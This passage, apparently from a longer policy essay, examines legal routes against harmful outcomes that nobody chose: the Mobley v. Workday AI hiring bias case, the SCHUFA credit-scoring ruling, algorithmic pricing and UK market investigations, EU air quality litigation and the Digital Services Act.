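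The most important ruling so far is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, a joint lawsuit that covers only people who sign up. The applicants had to be "similarly situated". Workday objected that they and their experiences differed too much, but Judge Lin held that they met the requirement because Workday's system for scoring, sorting, ranking or screening applicants was a "unified policy". Whether that system disadvantages older applicants matters to all of them.

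| Workday's objection in 2025 | Judge Lin's answer |
|---|---|
| It recommends nobody, because its AI cannot reject an applicant without the employer taking part | The AI need only take part in the decision, and a "low" match score could count as a refusal to recommend |
| Employers choose whether to switch the AI features on | The group includes only people whom the AI assessed |
| The effect varies from one employer to another | So it does between regions of a national company, and statistics can still show an overall effect |
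| Some applicants were unqualified, and some got interviews or offers | The harm is having to compete on unequal terms, whether or not the applicant would have got the job |

Workday also warned that the group could be enormous, because employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Judge Lin saw no reason to tell fewer people about the case if the company had plausibly disadvantaged a great many.

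A shared AI tool can therefore supply the single practice that the women at Wal-Mart lacked. Their managers made millions of decisions with nothing in common except an employer. Mobley's applicants say that the same system assessed them all, even though they applied to hundreds of different employers, which would otherwise have weakened their case. Handing work to a machine often makes it harder to find somebody responsible, but here it gave the applicants one defendant instead of hundreds.

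The order is a modest victory, though. At this stage a court requires little more than a plausible claim, and the only direct consequence was a notice to people who might want to join the case. The company could later present evidence that its system was not unified.

### Workday's objections

Workday soon disputed whether a "unified policy" could include HiredScore, a firm it had bought in 2024 whose features also rank applicants. It said these features were a separate product on separate technology. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reports that Judge Lin kept the applicants assessed by HiredScore's features in the group for the time being and postponed deciding whether the different scoring methods mattered.

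The rulings of 2026 mostly helped the applicants. In March, Judge Lin held that the age statute covers a practice's disparate impact on job applicants as well as employees (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have decided the opposite, so a higher court could still end the age claim. Workday asked to appeal at once, but Judge Lin refused in July because an immediate appeal would not end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

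In June she allowed claims under California's own discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this law makes an agent liable for its own actions on an employer's behalf. The applicants do not have to prove first that each employer broke the law, which matters greatly when an outcome is spread over hundreds of firms.

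The applicants did much worse when they asked for evidence. In May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. Workday's contract gives customers "all right, title and interest" in that data (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2026), so Workday did not control it. When the applicants had demanded data from outside organisations, some had told them to ask Workday. The judge also let Workday keep its bias tests secret, because its lawyers had chosen the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) recommends that other companies arrange their tests in the same way. If many do, people affected by a shared tool will often be unable to get the best evidence about it.

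In two filings on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a separate request to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to look at each job separately to see whether Workday had acted as anyone's agent.

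It also says there is no single system. The applicants complain about three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters to approach. Two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to set them up.

The point about separate products is easier to answer. If the features differ too much to count as one practice, the court could divide the applicants into a group for each feature. Each group's case would be smaller, but its members would still have a tool in common.

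The settings are a more serious problem. If a feature of Workday's software gives a CV much the same score whichever employer receives it, the employers share a practice, as schools do when they set the same exam. If the score depends mainly on what each employer has asked for, the employers share only a tool, like schools that print different exams on the same model of printer, and the applicants are in the same position as the women at Wal-Mart. Mobley's own complaint alleges that one Workday tool learns which candidates an employer has disfavoured and recommends fewer people like them. Such a tool could have a different bias at every company, which would make a common practice harder to show. Workday says that this tool only connects employers to other firms' AI.

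Workday's remaining arguments are about proof. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The data the applicants had obtained contained no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The expert also would not give an opinion on what had caused the rejections. Workday adds that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

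Although that comparison resembles the one between towns with and without pricing programs, it is less damaging than it sounds, because most applications everywhere end in rejection or silence. A court would need to know whether older applicants did worse than younger ones by a wider margin at the 112 employers than at the other 500, which nobody can work out without ages. Judge Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation year could stand in for age. Without such data, the applicants may lose even if they are right, because they have to prove the disparity.

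Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if Workday succeeds, the collective action will turn into individual suits. Most people would probably not sue on their own over a job they might never have got. The judge's doubts about the lawyers for the proposed classes are a further obstacle. In January, she said there was evidence that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

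### A credit score as a decision

A German credit agency, SCHUFA, made much the same argument as Workday and lost. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused a loan to someone identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When OQ asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but said the details were a trade secret.

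European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it had made no such decision because a bank, not SCHUFA, had refused the applicant's loan. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

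The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain. This gap is close to what Davies calls an accountability sink, and the Court closed it by attributing the decision to SCHUFA, which could explain it. An agency in SCHUFA's position now needs a legal basis for this kind of scoring, such as the person's explicit consent. The person can normally ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

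OQ did not have to belong to a protected group or produce any statistics, which makes this route much easier to use than Mobley's. However, the ruling allows people to contest only their own scores. A thousand people could each do so without anyone having to examine the pattern across their scores. A firm may also be able to avoid the rule by giving real weight to other information. A recruiter who reads every application that the software marks "low", and sometimes interviews the applicant, is probably not drawing strongly on the score. It is much less clear whether the rule applies if the recruiter only glances at those applications.

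### The US government's retreat

American claimants now have much less help from their government. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, supported Mobley in court. The agency relied on its own guidance about AI and disparate impact, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

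On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed and to give low priority to enforcing it. In September, the Associated Press reported that the Commission would close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

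An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so people like Mobley can still sue. But a public agency has investigative powers that they lack, and it might have obtained the data that the magistrate judge refused them. The retreat could also affect the courts. When Judge Lin held in March that applicants can bring age claims, she gave weight to the Commission's long-standing view that the statute covers them. If the Commission changed its view, that support would weaken, though she also relied on an earlier court decision.

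Some states are moving the other way. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. But this does not help a claimant show that fifty employers' AI systems amount to one practice.

### Patterns outside a protected group or without a shared tool

Even a complete victory for Mobley would leave many people without a legal claim. Suppose a screening system gives low scores to people who have changed careers twice, and ten employers follow its scores. A former chef who retrained as a nurse and then as an accountant is left off all ten shortlists. The scores may be useless for predicting who would do the job well, but American discrimination law gives the accountant no claim unless the scores also disadvantage a protected group. Tenants who pay more because their landlords share pricing software have the same difficulty,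 which is why the cases against RealPage rest on competition law.

The claim also fails if each employer has its own system. Suppose 500 firms each train a program on their own past hiring, and all 500 programs learn to mark down people over 50. Older applicants would be no better off than if one company had supplied the software, but they would have to bring 500 lawsuits, each with its own evidence. The Supreme Court said in a 2015 case about housing in Texas that a statistical disparity is not enough if the claimant cannot point to a defendant's policy that causes it, and no single defendant causes a gap across a whole labour market.

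Many future cases will probably fall in between. Software firms increasingly build rival hiring products on the same few language models. An applicant rejected by five of these products could argue that the underlying model is the shared practice. The firms would answer, as Workday does, that each product has its own instructions and settings. Instructions can matter a great deal, as they did in the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, so the applicant would have to show that the model lowers the scores of a protected group whatever instructions the firms add.

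The driver cannot use this route because the five stations run separate programs and the extra 2.5 cents a litre falls on everyone who buys petrol in the town.

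## Reviewing a market without proving that anyone broke the law

Competition law looks more promising for the driver because it deals with prices that several firms raise together, but it normally requires an agreement, and the five owners never made one. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. UK and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices", a wider term that covers firms that knowingly cooperate without a formal deal, for instance by telling one another their future prices.

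Firms can keep prices high without any contact. If a village has two bakeries, and each baker knows that the other will match any price cut by the next morning, neither has much reason to cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that it is "not in itself unlawful". The main reason is still the one the law professor Donald Turner gave in 1962, that a court could not sensibly order it to stop. Every seller thinks about what rivals will do, and a court can't tell a baker to set prices as if the other bakery didn't exist. This argument is about remedies, and customers still lose as much as if the bakers had met in secret.

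European law also forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position, but none of the five stations is dominant, and an authority would struggle to show that five unconnected owners are jointly dominant.

In its current guidance, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) accepts that repeated interaction between pricing algorithms may lead to a coordinated outcome even if the firms never explicitly coordinate. The CMA can take enforcement action against coordination only if there is an agreement or a concerted practice. When it reviews a whole market, however, it can examine whether and why prices are coordinated without establishing that the firms had any understanding.

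### RealPage and the state laws

The US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is on the border between an agreement and mere adaptation. Landlords did not have to agree on a rent with one another, but prosecutors could point to plenty of contact between them. ProPublica reports that the software used confidential data that landlords shared, some of which RealPage gathered through market surveys. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the software also had features designed to limit rent cuts, and RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers exchanged sensitive information.

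The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025).

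Landlords' lawyers and tenants' advocates largely agree that the RealPage settlement changes little. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, tells landlords they can carry on "mostly with business as usual". A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* says the settlement gives algorithmic price-fixing a green light. Both may be right. The settlement removes the contacts that prosecutors could attack, but RealPage can still recommend rents. If software can keep rents high using public listings, tenants will gain little. The problem is worse for petrol, because every station displays its price on a roadside sign.

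Some states have gone further. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents between owners, whether or not the data it uses are confidential. A Californian law in force since January 2026 covers any "common pricing algorithm", which roughly means a method that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. Firms may not use one as part of a conspiracy or pressure others into following its recommendations. The law also makes it harder for defendants to get a case thrown out early. The lawsuit over Californian filling stations mentioned earlier relies on this law.

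The driver would still lose in California, because each of the five programs has only one user. If three of the stations turned out to have bought the same product, the driver might have a case.

### How a UK market investigation works

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can investigate a market without suspecting anyone in it of breaking the law. Whish (2020) explains in *New Competition Tool*, a study for the European Commission, that an adverse finding does not make the firms guilty of anything. The CMA can require them to change their future behaviour, but it can't punish them for the past, and nobody receives compensation. This trade-off is reasonable for a driver who mainly wants cheaper petrol.

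The CMA has three tools of increasing strength.

| | Market review | Market study | Market investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Are there possible problems? | Are consumers worse off? | Does something in the market harm competition? |
| Evidence | Firms answer voluntarily | The CMA can compel answers | The CMA can compel answers |
| Time limit | None | 12 months | 18 months, plus up to 6 |
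| Can the CMA impose orders? | No | No | Yes |

The CMA opened a market study of private dentistry in March 2026. In *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study*, the CMA's chief executive, Cardell (2026), describes "systemic" problems without accusing any dentist of an offence: patients can't make well-informed choices, some regions are short of staff, commercial targets may not serve patients, and regulation may be both burdensome and partly ineffective.

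To open an investigation, the CMA needs reasonable grounds for suspecting that a "feature" of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. It often carries out a study first but doesn't have to. It can decline to investigate even when it has those grounds. Its policy is to go ahead only if its other powers would not work better, voluntary promises from the firms would not be enough, the problem is big enough to justify an investigation, and a suitable remedy is reasonably likely to be available.

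A feature of a market can be part of its structure, such as high barriers to new sellers, or the conduct of sellers or customers. The CMA notes that conduct includes failures to act, "whether intentional or not", and any other unintentional conduct, which makes the concept unusually well suited to outcomes that nobody chose. A high price is a symptom rather than a feature, so the CMA has to find what causes it.

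Three or four members of an independent panel usually make the decision. The panel has 28 people with experience in fields such as law, economics and business, and those who decide a case had no part in opening it. The CMA's board can suggest what they should look at, but it can't tell them what to conclude. They can require firms to hand over information and can commission surveys. They must publish provisional findings and give the main parties at least 21 days to comment. To find a problem, they must conclude that a feature of the market more likely than not harms competition.

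The baseline for comparison is how the market might look without the feature or its effects. The CMA calls this a well-functioning market, which does not have to be perfectly competitive.

**Imposing remedies.** If the panel members find harm, they have to consider as comprehensive a solution as is reasonable and practicable. They can accept binding promises, recommend that the government change the law, or impose orders. According to Whish, an order can ban a type of conduct, require a firm to supply something, regulate prices, or make a firm sell part of its business. In one case, lenders to poorer households had to give credit agencies full data on their customers' repayments, because other lenders could not compete without it. In another, the airport company BAA had to sell airports.

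The closest precedent for the filling stations is probably the cement market. In 2014 the CMA's predecessor concluded that the three largest producers in Great Britain were coordinating, and it did not have to prove that they had agreed to do so. It ordered one of them to sell a plant and banned the standard letters that producers used to announce price rises to all their customers at once.

Firms can challenge a CMA decision in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but only on the grounds that it was illegal, irrational or procedurally unfair. The tribunal can't overturn a decision just because it would have reached a different one. The CMA has to keep its remedies under review, and can change or end them if circumstances change.

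A market study can take 12 months and the investigation that follows can take another 24. The CMA then has up to 10 months to put remedies in place, so a driver who persuades it to start a study today may wait almost four years for cheaper petrol.

### The five stations under investigation

Suppose the driver's town is in the UK, with prices still given in euros. The first obstacle is the town's size, because the CMA says that the cost of investigating a very small market is generally not justified. An extra 2.5 cents a litre in one town is therefore unlikely to lead to an investigation. But in a country that uses 40 billion litres a year, the same increase at every station would cost drivers a billion euros a year. The driver should therefore ask for an investigation of pricing programs at filling stations generally. The CMA can look for a problem common to many local markets without studying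 each one in detail, as it did with funeral directors.

The panel members would then ask how the stations could keep prices up without an agreement. The CMA looks for three conditions. First, firms must be able to reach a coordinated outcome, which is plausible here because each program has access to the others' prices. Second, each firm must have an incentive to stick to that outcome. Third, outsiders must be unable to undermine it, so the panel members would check whether drivers can easily use stations in the next town or a new station can open.

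The second condition depends heavily on how quickly rivals respond. Suppose each station sells 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 11 cents, and so earns 1,100 euros. One of them cuts its price by 2 cents. Until the others respond, it sells 15,000 litres a day at a margin of 9 cents, and so earns 1,350 euros a day. If its rivals take a day to match the cut, it gains 250 euros. If they take ten minutes, it gains less than 2 euros. Once they have matched the cut, it sells 10,000 litres a day at the lower margin and earns 200 euros a day less than before, until prices go back up. Cutting prices therefore doesn't pay, which is why the programs stopped trying it.

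The fast responses look like a feature that harms competition, but the CMA also treats firms reacting to rivals' prices as a sign of a healthy market. The panel members would need evidence that these reactions keep prices up, such as the comparison between towns or a test that runs the five programs together.

#### Publishing prices

Germany has already tried the mildest remedy. In 2011 its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, finished a long inquiry into the petrol market. It concluded that five oil companies jointly dominated the market, but it had not proved an illegal agreement between them. Parliament then passed a law, and since 2013 petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authority, which passes the prices to apps so that drivers can find the cheapest station.

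But rivals can use the same data. According to the economist Fernando Luco, margins rose by about 9% on average when Chile's government began to publish station prices online, and they rose less where drivers compared prices more. Studies of the German scheme have produced conflicting results. In the driver's town, an app would probably help little at first, because it would list five stations that all charge 1.75. The reporting duty has been much more useful as a source of evidence, since Assad and colleagues could not have done their study without it.

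#### Slowing the programs down

The CMA could instead let stations change their prices only once a day, all at the same hour. In the example above, a station that cuts its price would then gain 250 euros on the first day and lose 200 on each later day that prices stay low. The cut would be profitable if prices stayed low for one more day, but not for two. The programs might therefore learn to respond to a cut by keeping prices low for longer.

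People have done something similar. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations have to announce their next day's price and keep to it for 24 hours. The economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that, over about three years, the largest sellers nevertheless got other stations to raise prices with them, partly by regularly making big increases on Thursdays, and that margins rose.

A softer version restricts only price increases. In 2011 Austria limited stations to one increase a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. This stops prices from climbing all afternoon, but rivals can still match a cut within minutes, so it doesn't fix the incentive in the example. Stations may also set a higher price at noon in case their costs rise before the next day.

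#### Hiding rivals' prices or adding a rival

An order could forbid programs to use competitors' prices. In the laboratory experiments by Keppo and colleagues, restricting one agent's access to its rival's past prices weakened coordination considerably. But a program that suddenly loses a third of its customers can infer that a rival has cut its price. The rule would also stop a station from responding to a rival's genuine bargain, and the CMA would have to inspect the software to enforce it.

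A forced sale would not help in this town, because the five stations already have different owners. It might help in a region where one chain owns most of the stations. In this town, the CMA could recommend that the council make land available for a sixth station. New stations tend to bring prices down, as the Californian study found, at least until the newcomer buys a pricing program too.

I would start with slower price changes, but only as a trial in some towns, with others left alone for comparison. The CMA's guidance provides for such trials. They take time, but evidence from Perth and Chile suggests that a sensible remedy can easily backfire.

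### Newer powers in Germany and an abandoned one in the EU

In 2011 the Bundeskartellamt could describe the petrol market's problems but had to leave the remedy to parliament. Since November 2023 it has been able to act after a sector inquiry if it finds a serious disruption of competition that has lasted or kept recurring for three years and will probably not end within the next two. For example, it can order firms to give rivals access to data or to change their contracts. It can make a firm sell assets only as a last resort, and only if the firm is dominant or similarly powerful. In 2025 it opened its first case under this power, on the wholesale fuel trade.

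The European Commission considered something similar for the whole EU. In June 2020 it announced that it might propose a New Competition Tool, which Whish describes as a way to impose remedies after a market investigation without finding an infringement, fining anyone or awarding compensation. By December the Commission had dropped the general tool in favour of what became the Digital Markets Act. The Act's main duties apply only to very large online platforms, so they would not cover five filling stations.

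### The case against remedies without wrongdoing

Businesses object that they can't plan around such powers. A firm can take legal advice, obey every rule and still have to sell part of its business. *Compete Overhaul*, from the newsletter tenpolicyupdates, makes this argument on behalf of British startups and adds that investors may stay away if they can't predict when an authority will step in.

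Defenders reply, correctly, that nobody is punished, but a forced sale can cost an owner more than a fine would. A better reply is that legislatures often change the rules for lawful businesses, and few people think a new safety standard is unfair because the old products were legal. Unlike a legislature, however, the CMA can't be voted out, and it chooses the market, investigates it, imposes the remedy and later decides whether to keep it. The objection about predictability therefore leads to an objection about how much power the CMA holds.

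The independent panel is part of the answer and still makes the decisions, but it may be replaced. In early 2026 the UK government consulted on replacing it with committees of the CMA's board. In May the government announced a Competition Reform Bill which, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, would introduce a new decision-making model in the panel's place. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the bill would also limit reviews to between 18 and 24 months. The prime minister changed in July, and tenpolicyupdates reported that the legislative programme was on hold. At the end of October, the government's page for the consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, still stated that officials were analysing the responses.

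The government argues that the change would make the board more accountable, and the CMA supports most of the package. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb broadly supports it too, but values the panel as "a fresh pair of eyes" and a check on the CMA's executives. The consumer organisation Which? considers the case for abolishing the panel flawed.

The consultation also proposed to replace the test of harm to competition with one of harm to consumers. This would help the driver, who could show that petrol costs more without having to establish whether the programs compete. The technology trade body CCIA (2026) objects that the change would weaken the conditions for using intrusive powers, while Linklaters expects little practical difference. In the House of Lords, one speaker pointed out that high prices can be a sign that a market is working properly (Parallel Parliament's *King's Speech Debate*,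 2026). Hayek would have agreed, since buyers can learn from a high price that something is scarce.

Either change might be defensible alone, but together they would give the CMA a broader question to answer and remove the outsiders who now answer it, while firms would still have only a narrow right of appeal. If the government makes both changes, it should at least let firms appeal on the merits. Regular reviews of remedies, which the consultation proposed holding at least every ten years, would also help, because an order written for today's pricing programs may not suit later ones.

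### Who can start a review

The driver cannot start a market investigation, but the CMA and eight regulators of particular industries, such as energy and water, can. None of those eight covers petrol stations. Ministers have a reserve power to order an investigation, but according to Whish, they had never used it by 2020.

Ordinary people can write to the CMA, but it has no duty to investigate. Consumer bodies designated by the government, including Which? and Citizens Advice, can make a "super-complaint" about a market, and the CMA must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. The driver's best move is therefore to send the evidence to one of these bodies, which can combine it with evidence from other towns. Complaining too early is risky, because if the CMA carries out a formal study and decides against an investigation, it can't open one on the same matter for two years unless circumstances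 change materially.

Someone affected by a refusal to refer a market for investigation can challenge it in the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The Association of Convenience Stores did this in 2005, after the Office of Fair Trading, which then made these decisions, refused to refer the grocery market. The office agreed to reconsider and made the reference in 2006. The association represented thousands of shops and could pay for lawyers, but a driver who has lost a euro on each tank of fuel is unlikely to hire them.

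## Setting a limit on the outcome and making an authority keep it

The CMA can decline to investigate petrol prices even if the driver's evidence is good, but European law on air quality leaves authorities much less choice. Nobody decides how dirty a city's air will be, because it depends on many drivers, boilers and firms. Even so, EU law limits the amount of certain pollutants in the air and makes each member state responsible for keeping to those limits. This is an outcome standard, a legal limit on a condition of the world rather than on anyone's conduct. People who rely on it have to show that the air is over the limit, but not that anybody misbehaved.

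### From a measurement to a plan

Nitrogen dioxide forms when fuel burns at high temperatures, and in most British cities it comes mainly from traffic and home heating. Since 2010, EU law has limited its yearly average to 40 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Suppose a monitor beside a busy road records 52, and the 20,000 vehicles that use the road each day account for 24 of those micrograms. Each vehicle adds about 0.001 micrograms on average. No driver breaks the law by using the road, and if one stayed at home, the reading would hardly change.

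The law makes the state responsible for dealing with this. Public authorities monitor the air, and if a pollutant is over its limit, they must draw up an air quality plan, which might include low-emission zones, cleaner buses or grants for new boilers. If they don't, affected people can ask a court to order one. Because legislators have already set the limit, nobody has to estimate what the air would be like without the traffic, as the driver had to do for prices.

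Causes still matter to some extent. The newest directive, whose articles appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)542* (2024), lets a state disregard pollution it can trace to natural sources, such as volcanic eruptions or dust from dry regions. A plan that restricts cars also won't help much if most of the pollution comes from wood stoves.

### Going to court for a plan

Dieter Janecek lived on Munich's central ring road, about 900 metres from a monitoring station. In 2005 and 2006, the station recorded particle levels above the limit on far more than the 35 days a year that German law allowed. He sued the state of Bavaria for an action plan that would cut those days to 35 a year. A Bavarian appeal court held that residents could demand a plan, but not one that guaranteed compliance in the short term. Germany's Federal Administrative Court found no right to a plan in German law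 alone and asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law gave him one.

In *Dieter Janecek v Freistaat Bayern* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that whenever pollution threatens to exceed a limit, the people directly concerned must be able to make the authority draw up a plan. The plan had to minimize that risk and bring pollution down gradually, but the authority could take opposing interests into account and did not have to ensure that pollution never exceeded the limit. National courts could check whether the plan met these requirements.

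A duty to plan requires a specific act, so a judge can order the authority to write the plan and later check whether it is good enough. The campaigners in Utah lost because they relied on a general duty to protect land, which did not require any specific act that a judge could order.

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, obtained a stronger ruling. The UK had 43 air quality zones, and 40 exceeded a nitrogen dioxide limit in 2010. The government expected 17 zones, including Greater London, to stay over the limit until after 2015. ClientEarth asked the High Court to order better plans, but the court refused, partly because such an order would involve political choices that were not for judges to make. The Court of Appeal also refused, but the UK Supreme Court found that the government was breaking EU law and asked the European Court what judges had to do about it.

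In *ClientEarth v The Secretary of State for the Environment* (2014), the European Court of Justice ruled that a government could not meet its duty on nitrogen dioxide just by writing a plan. Under the 2008 directive, which had replaced the one in Janecek's case, nitrogen dioxide limits "may not be exceeded" after the deadline, and the Court read this as a duty to achieve a result. National courts had to take any necessary measure, such as an order, to make the authority produce a plan that met the directive's conditions. Ministers could still choose between, say, charging drivers of old diesel cars and replacing buses, as long as their measures kept the period over the limit as short as possible.

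The UK Supreme Court then allowed ClientEarth's appeal, as Estates Gazette reports. In April 2015 the court ordered the government to produce new plans by the end of the year. ClientEarth went back to court over the next two plans, and the High Court found fault with both, in 2016 and 2018.

### Whether the orders made the air cleaner

Air pollution in Europe has fallen. In the newest directive, the Council of the EU credits three decades of EU and national legislation with "steady reductions" in harmful emissions. The legislators are judging their own work, and the legislation they credit includes rules for engines and factories as well as limits on pollution in the air.

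Results after court orders have been mixed. In 2019, four years after the UK Supreme Court's order, 33 of the 43 British zones were still over the yearly nitrogen dioxide limit. About ten were over it in 2021, but by then the pandemic had cut traffic and many old diesel cars had been scrapped. In March 2024, sixteen years after Janecek's victory, Bavaria's highest administrative court ordered Munich to tighten its plan, this time because of nitrogen dioxide on the same ring road.

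Enforcement against a government can be weak. When Bavaria refused to plan the diesel bans that its courts had ordered, the courts fined it, but the fines only moved money from one part of the state's budget to another. France's highest administrative court was tougher. It ordered the government to act in 2017, and in 2021 it made the state pay €10 million for half a year's delay, with most of the money going to public bodies that work on air quality. By 2023, Paris and Lyon were the only areas in the case still over the nitrogen dioxide limit.

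None of these figures separates the effect of a court order from the effect of cleaner engines, so it is uncertain how much cleaner the orders made the air. A better test would compare cities whose authorities were under orders with similar cities whose authorities were not. Even that comparison could overstate the orders' effect, because campaigners sue where the air is worst, and those places have the most to gain from newer cars. The orders did produce plans, some of which led to measures that might otherwise have come later or not at all, such as the charge on older vehicles that Birmingham introduced in 2021.

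### Compensation for damage to health

A right to a plan does not compensate people who have already become ill. In *JP v Ministre de la Transition écologique and Premier ministre* (European Court of Justice, 2022), a man from the Paris area asked the French state for €21 million. He said polluted air had damaged his health since 2003 and that France had let the pollution exceed EU limits.

A state that breaks EU law must compensate individuals only if the rule was meant to give them rights and the breach was serious enough and directly caused their loss. The Court held that the claim failed the first condition because the limits, though fairly clear and precise, were meant to protect public health and the environment in general. It added that people could still go to court to demand the measures the directives required, that national law might allow damages, and that national judges could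 enforce their orders with recurring penalties.

The same limit can entitle someone to a plan but not to compensation, which is odd but has a practical basis. A plan benefits everyone who breathes the air, and a judge can order one without deciding who fell ill because of the pollution. A claim for damages requires proof that dirty air caused one person's asthma, and a city might face a million such claims.

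The EU partly reversed this result in 2024. The new directive gives people a right to compensation if an authority intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on air quality plans and this damages their health. Exceeding the limit is not enough by itself. Suppose two cities have equally dirty air, but one adopts a proper plan on time and the other negligently goes three years without one. Only residents of the second city could claim compensation, and they would have to show that the missing plan, rather than pollution in general, had made them ill.

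Member states have until December 11, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some have waited until close to the deadline. Austria's government agreed on its bill on November 25 and planned to have it passed in December, according to APA-OTS's *Herbst der Ergebnisse* (2026). Countries that miss the deadline can expect a formal notice from the European Commission. In September the Commission sent such notices about several other directives and gave governments two months to respond, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

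The directive also halves the yearly limit for nitrogen dioxide to 20 micrograms from 2030. World Resources Institute's *Nearly half of EU cities do not yet meet new clean air* (2026) reports that 181 of 394 cities exceeded at least one of the 2030 limits in 2024. Clark's *Only three cities on track to meet EU air pollution limits* (2026) reports that only three of 40 major cities met them. States can postpone the deadline in places where it is hard to meet. In some cases they can postpone it until 2040, for instance where the air can only improve if a large share of homes replace their heating.

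### The duty of large platforms to reduce systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a different approach to outcomes that nobody chose. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, their operators must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from how their services are designed, how they work and how people use them. These include harm to elections, public health, children and mental well-being. The operators must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

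Suppose a video app recommends whatever keeps people watching, and many teenagers begin to sleep an hour less. No engineer wanted that, and it depends partly on what video makers post and what the teenagers' friends share. The operator still has to consider the risk and act on it. It can do so more easily than a city that wants cleaner air, because it can switch off automatic playback at midnight, while the city has to change the habits of thousands of drivers.

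But the Act sets no limit on lost sleep. The operator decides how to assess the problem and is the first to report how serious it is, and its critics then have to argue that the measures were inadequate. Air quality law would be much weaker if Munich could set its own limit on particles. A parent can complain to a national regulator and may be able to claim compensation for a loss caused by a breach of the Act, but has no clear right under the Act to have a judge order a better plan. The Commission can demand an action plan, but only after it has found a breach.

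A precise duty is also easier to enforce than a general duty to reduce risks. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. An investigator can check each of these without deciding how much harm to public debate is acceptable.

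### What this route needs

The comparison suggests five conditions for challenging an outcome through a legal limit.

| Condition | City air | Systemic risks of large platforms |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Micrograms per cubic metre | Varies with the risk, and the operator often chooses it |
| An agreed limit | In the directive | None |
| A named addressee with real powers | The state and the authorities it designates | The operator |
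| Standing, the right to bring a case | Affected residents and environmental groups | Mostly complaints to a regulator |
| A court able to order a plan | National courts | The Commission can demand a plan after finding a breach |

People can agree on a limit without thinking it ideal. The World Health Organization recommends a yearly average of no more than 10 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre of air, half of what the EU will allow from 2030. A court can enforce the legal limit without deciding which figure is better.

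Giving the authority real powers is probably the hardest condition to meet. A city can close a street to traffic, but it can't set emission standards for the cars that people buy. German cities complained about this in August 2026, shortly before the federal cabinet was due to approve the stricter limits. They wanted the federal and state governments to demand more from polluters, according to the German news report *Städte* (2026). If a government passes the duty to cities but keeps the powers needed to fulfil it, it creates an accountability sink of the kind Davies describes. Janecek avoided this by suing a state, and ClientEarth by suing a national minister.

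### Two outcomes that involve AI

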